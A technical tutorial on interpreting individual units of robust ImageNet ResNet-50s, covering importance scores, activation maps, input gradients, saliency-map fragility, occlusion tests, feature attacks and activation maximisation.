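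Few people need to train the model themselves. In 2020, Salman and colleagues released ImageNet networks trained at a range of radii, and Lunk and colleagues took their ResNet-50s from that collection. One can choose a few dozen images beforehand, compute the gradient of the same output on those images at each radius, and keep the smallest radius at which the maps become readable. All the maps have to be scaled for display in the same way. Lunk and colleagues, for example, take the largest absolute value across the three colours at each pixel and stretch the result to the range from 0 to 1. Under this scaling, a single extreme pixel darkens everything else, so a noisy map can look sparse. Checking the next radius up is also useful, because a feature that appears at one radius and vanishes at the next may reflect that one checkpoint more than anything the images have in common.

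## Choosing a unit and locating its feature in a photograph

The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and few people will want to inspect them all. Someone who wants to know what the network uses to recognise one class, such as "drake", can start with the units that contribute most to that class's logit.

### Ranking units by their contribution to a class

*Salient ImageNet* ranks units using the arithmetic of the last layer. One collects the training images that the robust model assigns to class $c$, whether or not the model is right, and averages each unit's activation over them. Multiplying this average $\bar a_j$ by the unit's weight gives its importance score for the class:

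$$\mathrm{IV}_{c,j} = w_{cj}\,\bar a_j$$

The logit is a sum, so the 2,048 scores plus the bias $b_c$ equal the class's average logit on those images. Each score is therefore one unit's average contribution to the logit.

Suppose three units have these values for "drake":

| Unit | Mean activation | Weight to "drake" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
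| C | 1.2 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

Unit A is the most active but contributes only a third as much as B. It might respond to something common in photographs of ducks that does little to identify a drake. Unit C is also more active than B, but it lowers the class score.

A unit with the same positive weight to every class can rank high on this score for all of them, even though its contribution cancels in the softmax. Subtracting the unit's average weight over all classes from $w_{cj}$ before multiplying removes this shared part. To find out why the model predicted "drake" over a particular rival, one can replace $w_{cj}$ with the difference between the two classes' weights. Averaging over images also hides rare features. A unit that adds 3 to the logit on 2% of the images and nothing on the rest scores only 0.06.

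*Salient ImageNet* kept the five highest-scoring units for each of 232 classes. Spurious features appeared at every rank and were more common at the fourth and fifth, so the researchers suggested that a thorough search should cover more than five units per class.

### Ranking units by their connection with errors

Units can also be chosen by how much their activations reveal about a classifier's mistakes. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021), Singla, Nushi and colleagues took all the images with a given label or a given prediction and recorded whether the classifier got each one wrong. They then kept the 20 units whose activations had the highest mutual information with that record. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The units came from a robust ResNet-50, but the errors could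 come from any classifier.

For example, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the training images labelled "purse". The error rate was 41.8% among images where the activation of one robust unit, which appeared to respond to buckles, was below 0.364. These figures imply that 47% of the purse images were below the threshold and that the error rate on the rest was 21%. Knowing which side of the threshold an image falls on therefore reduces the uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong only slightly, from 0.89 bits to 0.85, but the images below the threshold account for 64% of the errors.

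Mutual information can't identify a feature that the classifier relies on successfully. If the classifier makes no errors on a class, every unit's mutual information with the errors on that class is zero. *Salient ImageNet*, for example, describes a standard classifier that was right on all the tested images of both "ostrich" and "triumphal arch". Adding strong noise to the spurious regions reduced its accuracy almost to zero on ostriches, but only to around 40% on arches.

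The importance score can miss features that cause errors. For images labelled "maillot" (a swimsuit), Singla and colleagues found that the standard model's error rate rose from 65.9% to 75.6% when a water unit was highly active. A unit that counts against its class has a negative importance score and would rank near the bottom. The score also uses the robust model's weights, so it describes that model's decisions. The importance score is therefore better for learning what a robust network uses to recognise a class, and mutual information is better for investigating why a particular classifier fails.

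### Top-activating images and the activation map

The next step is to find the images that activate the chosen unit most. *Salient ImageNet* selected the top five from the images the robust model assigned to the class. These images show what the unit contributes to that class but could hide that the unit is polysemantic, so the top images from the whole training set are worth checking too.

The top images often share several things. In an example from Singla and colleagues, every photograph contained sky, water and ground. An activation map can show which of these activates the unit. The map is made by taking the unit's 7 by 7 grid of values for a photograph before the network averages them, rescaling the grid to run from 0 to 1, and enlarging it to the size of the photograph. It is usually displayed in colour on top of the photograph. In the example, the bright areas were on the ground.

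The unscaled grid also shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the activation. The activation is the average of the 49 cells, so each cell contributes one forty-ninth of its value. If three cells hold 6, 4 and 2 and the rest are zero, the activation is $12/49$, or about 0.24, and the first cell supplies half of it.

Rescaling discards the absolute values, so the map looks equally bright whether the unit peaks at 0.2 or at 9.8. If the method also subtracts the smallest value, a nearly flat grid with values between 5.0 and 5.1 becomes a high-contrast map that makes the unit appear to respond in only one place. When comparing photographs, it is best to scale all the maps by the same maximum, or at least to write the activation beside each map.

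The map is also coarse. Its smooth outlines come from interpolation between cells that each correspond to a 32-pixel square, and each cell draws on a much wider area than its square. The first layer's filters are 7 pixels wide and the pooling step adds 4. Each block then contains one three-by-three convolution, which widens the area by 8 pixels in the first stage, 16 in the second, 32 in the third and 64 in the fourth. With 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in the four stages, the total width is

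$$7 + 4 + 3\cdot 8 + 4\cdot 16 + 6\cdot 32 + 3\cdot 64 = 483 \text{ pixels},$$

more than twice the width of the photograph. Pixels near the centre of this area usually matter most, because many more paths through the network connect them to the cell. Even so, a bright cell over the water doesn't prove that the pixels in its square caused the response. The duck above the water may also have contributed.

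Some maps cover more than one candidate feature. For example, one map in *Salient ImageNet* covers both a cougar and the wires of its cage. The researchers could identify the wires as the feature only by altering the photograph to raise the unit's activation. The crowd study in which workers judged whether such features belong to the object relied mainly on these maps.

### The input gradient of the unit

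The unit's input gradient gives finer detail. A forward pass on the photograph, followed by a backward pass from $a_j$, computes $\partial a_j/\partial x$. Differentiating a single cell of the grid instead, such as the brightest, shows which pixels affect that cell. Both gradients are zero if the cells being differentiated are all zero, so the method works only on photographs that activate the unit.

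The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the activation, which can differ greatly from how much each pixel contributed to the activation. Suppose a unit computes $x_1 + 5x_2$ from two pixel values, which are 2 and 0. The gradient is (1, 5), so the second pixel looks five times as important, but the whole activation of 2 comes from the first. The gradient can also understate a pixel's contribution. If a unit's activation rises with a pixel value but stops rising once that value reaches 1, and the pixel value is 3, the gradient is zero even though setting the pixel to 0 would switch the unit off.

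Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, known as gradient-times-input, corrects the first error, giving the right division of (2, 0) in the two-pixel example. It doesn't correct the second, because the gradient there is still zero. The map also depends on which colour has the value zero. If black is zero, black pixels can never appear in the map, so a unit that responds to black fur would seem to respond to something else. If the software first subtracts the dataset's average colour, pixels of that colour are missing instead.

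Gradient-times-input has also done badly in tests of whether a map depends on the model. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reviews experiments in which other researchers randomised a network's weights or its training labels. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but gradient-times-input maps largely didn't. A likely reason is that multiplying by the image copies its outlines into the map.

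Another variant is SmoothGrad, which for a unit computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial a_j(x+g_i)}{\partial x},$$

where each $g_i$ is an array of random Gaussian noise. Zhang and Zhu used 100 copies and noise with a standard deviation equal to 10% of the range of pixel values. They applied it to the log-probability of a class, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad led them to the same conclusion about how robust and standard networks differ.

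Noise of that size is large compared with the changes used in adversarial training. On a 224 by 224 crop with values from 0 to 1, its $\ell_2$ norm is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, or 13 times the radius of 3 used to train the robust network in *Salient ImageNet*. The unit's activation on the noisy copies is therefore worth checking, because if the unit is inactive on most of them, most of the gradients being averaged will be zero. For a robust model, the plain gradient is a sensible first choice because it is usually clean enough to read.

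### Testing whether large gradients mark useful pixels

A clean map is only useful if the pixels it highlights matter. Shah and colleagues tested this for the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets. One kept only the highest-ranked fraction $k$ of each image's pixels and the other kept only the lowest-ranked fraction, with the remaining pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and compared the two accuracies:

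$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the lowest-ranked pixels are more informative than the highest-ranked ones. Retraining is necessary because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing, so its accuracy could drop for that reason alone.

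For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were worse for recognising the class than those with the smallest. Robust ResNets had positive scores, whether trained with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limits. The difference between standard and robust networks was less consistent for small fully connected networks. On photographs of house numbers, the standard network's score was already positive, and the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10\%$. On pictures of clothing, the standard network did no better than a random ranking for most values of $k$.

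Gong and colleagues later used the same measure and also found that robust training can improve the ranking, but two of their other results differed from Shah and colleagues'. Their standard network had a small positive score, and their scores peaked at the smallest radius, whereas Shah and colleagues found that larger radii gave larger scores on all four datasets. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so Shah and colleagues' result is a weak reason to choose a large radius.

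The measure may also favour robust models. It tests whether the remaining pixels help a new network recognise the class, which doesn't prove that the original network used them. If the highest-ranked pixels trace the outline of a dog, the new network can learn from the shape of the zeroed area as well as from the colours of the remaining pixels. Robust models' gradients follow outlines more closely, which could explain part of their advantage.

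Shah and colleagues addressed the first problem with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so neither kind of network relied on the pattern. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

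The researchers attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which a standard network's gradient also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they retrained standard networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer.

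A version with ten pixel values shows how this happens. One of the first five values is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify every image correctly by adding up the first five values. Its gradient is then the same for all five, even though four of them are zero in each image. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, standard networks had this kind of gradient, whereas networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.35 had a large gradient only at the non-zero value.

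Simple arithmetic suggests why adversarial training reduces leakage. An attacker who lowers each of the five values by 0.35 can reduce the sum from 1 to $-0.75$ and change the predicted class. A network that ignores values between $-0.35$ and 0.35 is safe from this attack because the four zeros no longer affect its output. Their gradients are therefore zero. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training reduces leakage in larger networks.

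Leakage would be a serious problem for locating a unit's feature. If water is usually in the lower half of the training photographs, the gradient of a water unit in a standard network might highlight the lower half of a photograph even when the water is at the top. The BlockMNIST results suggest that a robust network is less prone to this error, but they concern logits rather than individual units.

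### Why clean logit gradients don't guarantee clean unit gradients

Most studies of robust gradients differentiate the loss or a class score. Shah and colleagues used logits and found similar results for the loss, and Zhang and Zhu used log-probabilities. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines a saliency map as the gradient of a class score. These results may not apply to individual units, because a logit's gradient is a weighted sum of the units' gradients and noise can cancel in the sum.

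Suppose two units have gradients $s + n$ and $s - n$, where $s$ is a clear outline of a duck and $n$ is noise, and both have a weight of 1 to the class. The logit's gradient is

$$(s+n) + (s-n) = 2s,$$

which is perfectly clean. If $n$ is three times as large as $s$, however, neither unit's own map will show a recognisable duck.

The noise doesn't have to be exactly opposite for the sum to be cleaner. If 100 units share the outline $s$ and each adds independent noise of equal size, the outline grows 100-fold in the sum but the noise only about tenfold. This example overstates the effect, because real units respond to different things and don't all share one outline, but a logit map can still be considerably cleaner than the maps of its units.

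Conversely, a logit map may look noisy because hundreds of minor units each add a little noise, even though the few units with high importance scores have clear maps. Checking whether a unit's map is clear therefore requires computing that unit's gradient, even when the logit map is noisy.

### Small changes that alter the map

Gradient maps can also change when the photograph hardly does. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that would alter the map of a class score without changing the predicted class. They used gradient ascent to increase the difference between the new and original maps for SqueezeNet, a small standard network, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In one example, the network still classified the photograph as a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted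 a cloud above the truck.

Random noise is more relevant than the targeted attacks to most people who interpret units, because they don't expect anyone to tamper with their photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 in 512 ImageNet photographs. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. These pixels make up about 2% of an image, so an overlap of 30% is well above chance, but it is too low to justify conclusions about individual pixels. The overall shape of the maps didn't change much under random noise, so broad locations are more reliable than fine detail, although the targeted attacks could move the shape a long way.

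A second-order approximation explains this sensitivity. If a photograph changes by $\delta$, the gradient of an output changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. If the output curves sharply, its gradient can be quite different at a nearby point, even if the output is almost the same. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient is correct at both points, and that the instability comes from the network rather than from the method of calculation.

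Gong and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training can make saliency maps more stable, but this is only a side effect. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a form of adversarial training designed to protect the maps themselves. On handwritten digits, it made the maps much harder to alter with little effect on accuracy, and it also improved the maps of unaltered images.

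These experiments used class scores, so they don't show how stable a unit's gradient is. A simple test is to add slight random noise to several copies of the photograph, compute the unit's map for each, and keep only the areas highlighted in all of them.

### Covering the region

The most direct way to confirm a location is to cover it and measure how far the unit's activation falls. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.8 on a photograph of a duck, and its activation map highlights the water. Covering the water might lower the activation to 0.3, a fall of 83%, while covering an equal area of sky might lower it to 1.7, a fall of 6%. The sky comparison is necessary because covering any part of a photograph can disturb a unit. Researchers should choose the region by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking all pixels where the activation map exceeds 0.5, so that they can't adjust the region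 until the result looks convincing.

The choice of covering matters. *Salient ImageNet* avoided black patches when testing how classifiers depend on a region, because the classifiers had not trained on images with black areas and might fail for that reason alone. The researchers added noise in proportion to the activation map instead:

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random Gaussian noise, $m$ is the map scaled from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. They used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the contents of the region recognisable. This mild noise is suitable for measuring the classifier's accuracy, as they did. But a robust unit's activation might stay high under it, even when the region contains the unit's feature.

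It is safer to test a unit with several coverings, such as the photograph's average colour, a heavy blur, and a patch copied from elsewhere in the picture. If the activation falls with only one of them, the covering itself may be the cause, for example because a grey rectangle adds sharp edges. Comparing coverings can also suggest what the unit responds to. A heavy blur removes ripples but keeps the colour of the water, so a unit that stays active under the blur but not under a patch of grass may respond to the colour.

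The opposite test is to keep the region and cover everything else. If the activation stays near 1.8, the water alone is enough to activate the unit. If it falls sharply, the unit also depends on something outside the region, such as the duck or the shoreline. Comparing the 7 by 7 grids before and after covering shows whether the activation fell in the cells over the water or in other cells, which the average alone doesn't show.

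To test the unit's gradient with the same method, one covers the 10% of pixels with the largest gradients, then the 10% with the smallest, then a random 10%, and compares how far the activation falls each time. This resembles Shah and colleagues' experiment without the retraining. Their own tests without retraining gave broadly similar but less consistent results, particularly when only a small fraction of the pixels remained. Covering only 10% of the pixels should reduce that problem. The covered pixels still leave the image unnaturally speckled, so the comparison with random pixels is essential. A single photograph is not enough. Several dozen, including some on which the unit is only moderately active, give a much better idea of whether the gradient can be trusted for that unit.

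## Changing a photograph to raise one unit's activation

Covering a region tests whether a unit depends on something inside it, but someone has to choose the region first, and it often contains several things. The feature attack starts from a real photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the unit's gradient until the unit is much more active. The viewer then looks for what has become stronger in the image. In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues used this method to raise one unit of a robust network at a time, which added stripes or red limbs to photographs. Singla and colleagues named the method and used it on units whose activation maps were ambiguous.

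### The procedure

For a photograph $x$ and a unit with activation $a_j$, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} a_j(x+\delta),$$

where $\rho$ limits the total change. Practitioners approximate the solution with the projected gradient steps used in adversarial training. Each round computes the unit's input gradient $g^t = \nabla_x a_j(x^t)$ at the current image and takes a step of length $\alpha$ along it:

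$$\tilde{x}^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_2}$$

If the new image is further than $\rho$ from the original, the projection shrinks the whole change to length $\rho$:

$$x^{t+1} = x + (\tilde{x}^{t+1} - x)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho}{\|\tilde{x}^{t+1} - x\|_2}\right)$$

With $\rho = 3$, for example, a change of length 6 would be halved at every pixel. In pseudocode, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

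```
x_new = x
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of a_j with respect to the pixels, at x_new
    if length(g) = 0: stop
    x_new = x_new + alpha * g / length(g)
    d = x_new - x
    if length(d) > rho: d = d * rho / length(d)
    x_new = clip(x + d, 0, 1)
return x_new
```

The clipping on the second-to-last line can't push the change past the limit, because the original values lie between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves the new ones closer to them. The attack stops at once on a photograph that doesn't activate the unit at all, because the gradient there is zero. Adding a little random noise first sometimes gets it started.

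Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step equally long. Some implementations skip this division, so their steps are shorter where the gradient is small.

### How it differs from an ordinary attack

Ordinary adversarial attacks, such as those in the code libraries Torchattacks and ARES, change an image to raise the classification loss, which requires a label. They keep the change too small to notice. By default, ARES lets each pixel value change by at most 4/255. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 0.1%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained against attacks of that size fell from 57.9% to 35.2%.

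A feature attack raises a unit's activation rather than the loss, so it needs no label. The change must be visible, because the altered photograph is the result. *Salient ImageNet* set the attack radius $\rho$ to 500, about 167 times the radius of 3 used to train its robust ResNet-50. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, 2020) also used an attack to explain a network, but aimed it at a class label instead of a unit. As the changes accumulated, they began to show recognisable features of that class.

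### Whether a limit of 500 limits anything

The published settings differ a good deal. The fourth column gives the furthest an attack could travel if every step had the stated length.

| Attack | Steps | Step size | Steps × size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, for training | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, for raising a unit | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Singla and colleagues | 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
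| *Salient ImageNet* | 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without the scale of the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance between two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, such as a black one and a white one, is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$, so a limit of 500 has no effect.

The appendix of *Salient ImageNet* that describes the attack does not state the scale of the pixel values or whether the steps are normalised. The scale is most likely 0 to 1, because Engstrom and colleagues used it and *Salient ImageNet* took both the method and the training radius of 3 from the same line of work. A scale from 0 to 255 would also contradict the published pictures, in which the changes are visible. A limit of 500 on that scale would equal 1.96 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than the training radius. Spread evenly over the whole photograph,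 that would change each value by about 1.3 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, far too little to see.

A third possibility is that the attack worked on standardised pixels, which the software produces by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet the standard deviation is about 0.225, so a limit of 500 would equal roughly 112 on the scale from 0 to 1. That limit could restrict the attack, but it would still allow an average change of 74 steps out of 255, enough to repaint most of the picture.

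The evidence on normalisation is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues normalised the steps of their training attack, and a commenter on GitHub pointed to the same normalisation in the code library they used. But a normalised step of 40 is 13 times the training radius and moves the average pixel value by 0.10. Without normalisation, the same setting could give a much shorter step. If the unit's gradient had a length of 0.05, the step would have a length of 2. Anyone reproducing the pictures should check the code for normalisation and report the measured distance between the original and altered photographs.

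If the limit has no effect, lowering $\rho$ from 500 to 400 will not change the result, but stopping after 10 steps instead of 25 may change it considerably. The photograph then stays recognisable because of the early stop and any areas where the gradient is small. It would therefore be wrong to assume the picture shows the smallest change that strongly activates the unit, or the best change within a known distance. It also isn't safe to compare two units on the assumption that the same settings changed their photographs equally.

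### The cougar and the wires

In the *Salient ImageNet* photograph of a cougar behind wires, the activation map is too coarse to show which of the two the unit responds to. The feature attack can help distinguish them because it changes individual pixels. It should strengthen the cougar's fur or face if the unit responds to the cougar, or make the wires bolder or more numerous if the unit responds to the wires. The attack strengthened the wires, and the researchers concluded that the unit responds to wires.

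In an earlier, less clear example from Singla and colleagues, one unit's activation maps highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The feature attack strengthened the limbs and tail, which the researchers took to be the feature. They also noted that the strengthened limbs appeared on a green background. The pictures can't show whether the unit's activation depends on the green, because all of them started from photographs of monkeys.

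In both examples, the attack shows what would raise the activation further, which may differ from what produced it. Suppose a unit responds to both fur and wires, but its response to fur can't exceed 1. In a photograph with plenty of fur and faint wires, the fur contributes 1.0 and the wires 0.2. The attack would strengthen only the wires, because more fur would add nothing, even though fur accounts for most of the activation. Covering each in turn would reveal this, since the activation would fall from 1.2 to 0.2 without the fur but only to 1.0 without the wires. Another useful check is to reverse the sign of the gradient so that the attack lowers the activation. Whatever fades as the activation falls is supporting it.

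A natural next step would be to test the cougar unit on photographs of cougars in the open and photographs of wires with no animal behind them. If "wires" is the correct label, the unit should be active on the photographs of wires and much less active on those of cougars.

The feature attack contributed little to the labels of *Salient ImageNet*. Workers had to explain each judgement, and they mentioned the "highlighted" picture (the activation map) over 1,200 times and the "amplified" picture (the feature attack) 29 times. However, the instructions allowed them to ignore the amplified picture unless the highlighted region covered more than one object, and gave the cougar and wires as an example. This makes the count poor evidence of how useful the attack is. In their earlier study, Singla and colleagues asked workers directly which view helped most, and about half of the 5,971 answers chose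 the feature attack, alone or together with the map.

### Why the method often fails on standard networks

The same procedure can raise a unit's activation in a standard network without visibly changing the photograph. A small step along the gradient raises the activation by about the length of the step times the length of the gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 5 in a standard network and 0.1 in a robust one, and stays constant along the way. Raising the activation by 2 then takes a change of length 0.4 in the standard network and 20 in the robust one. Spread evenly over the photograph, on a scale of 0 to 255, the change for the standard network alters each pixel value by about 0.25, and the change for the robust network alters each by about 13. A real gradient from a robust network usually concentrates on part of the picture, which makes the change easier to see.

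Large budgets don't necessarily help. If the gradient points in a new direction after every step, successive steps partly cancel. In the extreme case of 200 unrelated steps of length 1, the image would end at a distance of only about 14 from where it started, and the change would look like faint static. Engstrom and colleagues found that the pictures they got from standard networks often resembled the starting image, and the rest mostly contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

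In a related experiment on the whole penultimate layer, they altered one photograph to make its 2,048 activations match those of another, and varied how far the altered photograph could be from the original. With a standard network, they could nearly match the activations while staying close to the original, so two photographs with completely different contents could have almost the same activations. With a robust network, they couldn't match the activations closely until the permitted distance was much larger than the training radius. Even under a tight limit, the altered photograph began to show features of the other one.

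This is good evidence that activations in a robust network are hard to change without visibly changing the photograph, but it concerns all the units together, and a single unit could still have a large, noisy gradient. One can check for this by measuring the smallest change to the photograph that doubles the unit's activation. If that change is smaller than the training radius, the attack's pictures for that unit are not very trustworthy.

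Singla and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on five classes, including "water jug" and "horned viper", and found the robust network's pictures much easier to interpret. They relied on their own judgment of the pictures and recommended a proper study with human participants.

### How the pictures can mislead

The attack may add ripples to the sky, even if the unit showed no response there in the original photograph. The activation is an average over the 7 by 7 grid, so raising a cell in the sky from 0 to 5 adds about 0.10, the same as raising a cell over the lake from 5 to 10. The added ripples would support "ripples" as a description of what the unit detects, but it is a common mistake to treat their location as evidence of where the unit responded in the original photograph. Comparing the grids from before and after the attack shows whether the unit now responds in new places.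 To keep the change where the unit originally responded, one can set the gradient to zero outside the highlighted region at every step, or maximise only the cells that were already active.

The result can also depend on the starting photograph, because gradient ascent follows the small changes that raise the activation fastest from there. If a unit responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, raising its activation might add whiskers to one photograph and headlights to another. Starting only from the top images of one class, as *Salient ImageNet* did, could hide this. However, in the pictures Engstrom and colleagues published, raising a given unit's activation in a robust network produced the same kind of feature from different photographs, and even from noise.

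Still, such consistency isn't guaranteed. When Singla and colleagues showed feature visualisations to 14 machine-learning practitioners, four could not describe the features in one of the two groups they inspected. One difficulty was that a unit could represent two things, such as sky and wires. Wires often appear against the sky, so five similar photographs may not be enough to tell whether a unit responds to wires, to sky, or only to both together. The practitioners who had trouble asked for more than five examples.

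With a large enough budget, the attack adds features the photograph never had. Engstrom and colleagues deliberately added stripes this way. To preserve the original content, they stopped early, once the chosen unit had a higher activation than every other unit in the layer. But activation scales differ between units. The thresholds that Singla and colleagues' method chose for separating likely errors ranged from 0.06 for one robust unit to 2.90 for another. Pushing a unit that is normally below 0.1 past every other unit could take it far outside its usual range. It seems better to stop at the unit's highest activation on any real photograph.

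Strong attacks can also produce strange colours that viewers mistake for the feature. In Singla and colleagues' study, workers described one unit for the class "white shark" as "psychedelic colors" and one for "sea cucumber" as "rainbow". They probably weren't describing the original photographs, but they may have been describing the activation maps, which are also brightly coloured, rather than the attacked images.

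### Controls

The most important control is to repeat the attack on the same photograph, with the same settings, for several randomly chosen units. Wires are thin and have sharp edges, so the attack may easily make them bolder whichever unit it targets. If the wires in the cougar photograph also grow for ten random units, their growth is weak evidence of what the original unit detects. The comparison is fairer if the random units are also active on the photograph, and if the person judging the pictures doesn't know which unit was used for each. Recording how much the other units' activations rise also helps. If hundreds of them rise as much as the chosen one, relative to their usual range, the picture shows something much less specific than one unit's feature.

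The starting photographs should include some that activate the unit strongly, some that activate it moderately, and some from unrelated classes. For the wire unit, these could be a birdcage, a fence in front of grass, an empty sky and an indoor scene. If the attack adds wires to all of them, the description is much more convincing. If it adds wires to the fence but only deepens the blue of the sky, the unit probably responds to more than one feature.

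Finally, the attack should run at several budgets that take effect. The table gives the average change per pixel value, in steps out of 255, when a change of each length is spread evenly over the whole photograph or over a tenth of it.

| $\rho$ (pixels from 0 to 1) | Whole photograph | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 21 |
| 30 | 20 | 62 |
| 100 | 66 | 208 |

The attack takes 25 normalised steps of length $\rho/10$, which can cover up to 2.5 times the limit $\rho$, so it has a fair chance of reaching that limit. A feature that grows steadily from something already visible at $\rho = 10$ is easier to connect with the original photograph than one that first appears at $\rho = 100$, because by then the attack may have replaced much of the original detail.

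## Generating an image that maximises a unit's activation

A feature attack starts from a photograph, so the resulting image mixes the unit's feature with the photograph's content. Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, avoids this by starting from an image with no content, usually noise. Patterns in the resulting image may come from the network, the random start or the method's settings, and these sources are hard to tell apart.

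### The procedure

The goal is the image $x^* = \arg\max_x a_j(x)$, though in practice people settle for a local maximum. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_j(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the loop of the feature attack without the limit on distance, since there is no original to preserve.

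Optimisation commonly starts from a plain grey image with a little random noise. If the unit's activation on that image is zero, it has no gradient, so one can try a different starting image or maximise the unit's value just before the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes between maximising a whole channel and maximising a single cell of its grid. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, maximising a channel's average over its 49 cells is the same as maximising the corresponding penultimate unit. The average rises whenever another cell becomes active, so the image tends to fill with copies of the feature. An image full of wheels therefore doesn't mean that the unit responds to crowds of wheels. Maximising only the centre cell doesn't reward this repetition. To visualise a class, Olah and colleagues recommend maximising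 its logit rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the logits of the other classes.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it is usually run for a fixed number of steps; Engstrom and colleagues used 200. As with a feature attack, it helps to save the image when the activation passes the unit's highest value on any real photograph, because later images drive the unit outside its normal range.

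### Why a standard network gives noise

This procedure mostly fails on a standard network. Olah and colleagues found that the image fills with fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next, even with a carefully tuned learning rate. Part of the real feature usually appears after enough steps, but the patterns dominate. Olah and colleagues suspect that the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. This is plausible because many tiny changes can add up to a large activation, and the objective gives a recognisable image no higher score than static that activates the unit equally.

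Part of the pattern comes from the architecture. A ResNet-50's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so along a row, four filter positions cover one pixel, three cover the next, and so on. In two dimensions, 16, 12 or 9 positions cover each pixel. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all these positions, so even if every contribution were equal, some pixels would get 1.8 times the gradient of others nearby, in a regular grid. The pooling step and later layers that skip positions add coarser grids. But a robust ResNet-50 has the same architecture and produces recognisable images, so the architecture can't be the main cause.

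### What the remedies do

Most remedies either subtract a penalty $R$, so that the ascent maximises $a_j(x) - \lambda R(x)$, or change how each step updates the image. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 224 pixels, faint static alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 has a total variation of $223 \times 0.2 \approx 45$, while one sharp edge from black to white has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore discourages static far more than a single edge. However, twenty thin black wires on a white background have forty such edges and a total variation of 40, nearly as much as the static, so the penalty would also suppress wires when a unit responds to them. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves strong edges, reduces this problem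 a little.

Random transformations instead shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, and the software computes the gradient on the altered copy. The grid in the gradient stays fixed to the network's filters, so after a one-pixel shift it lands on different pixels of the image, and over many steps it averages out. A one-pixel shift hardly affects a shape 30 pixels wide. Lucent, a widely used library, shifts the image by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it, then shifts it again by up to 4.

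A Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to pixel-sized ripples, and adjusts the strength of each wave in place of the pixels. Let $\hat{x}_k = s_k c_k$ be the strength of wave $k$, where $s_k$ is its typical strength in photographs and $c_k$ is the number the ascent changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial c_k} = s_k\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial \hat{x}_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\hat{x}_k = \eta\, s_k^2\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial \hat{x}_k}.$$

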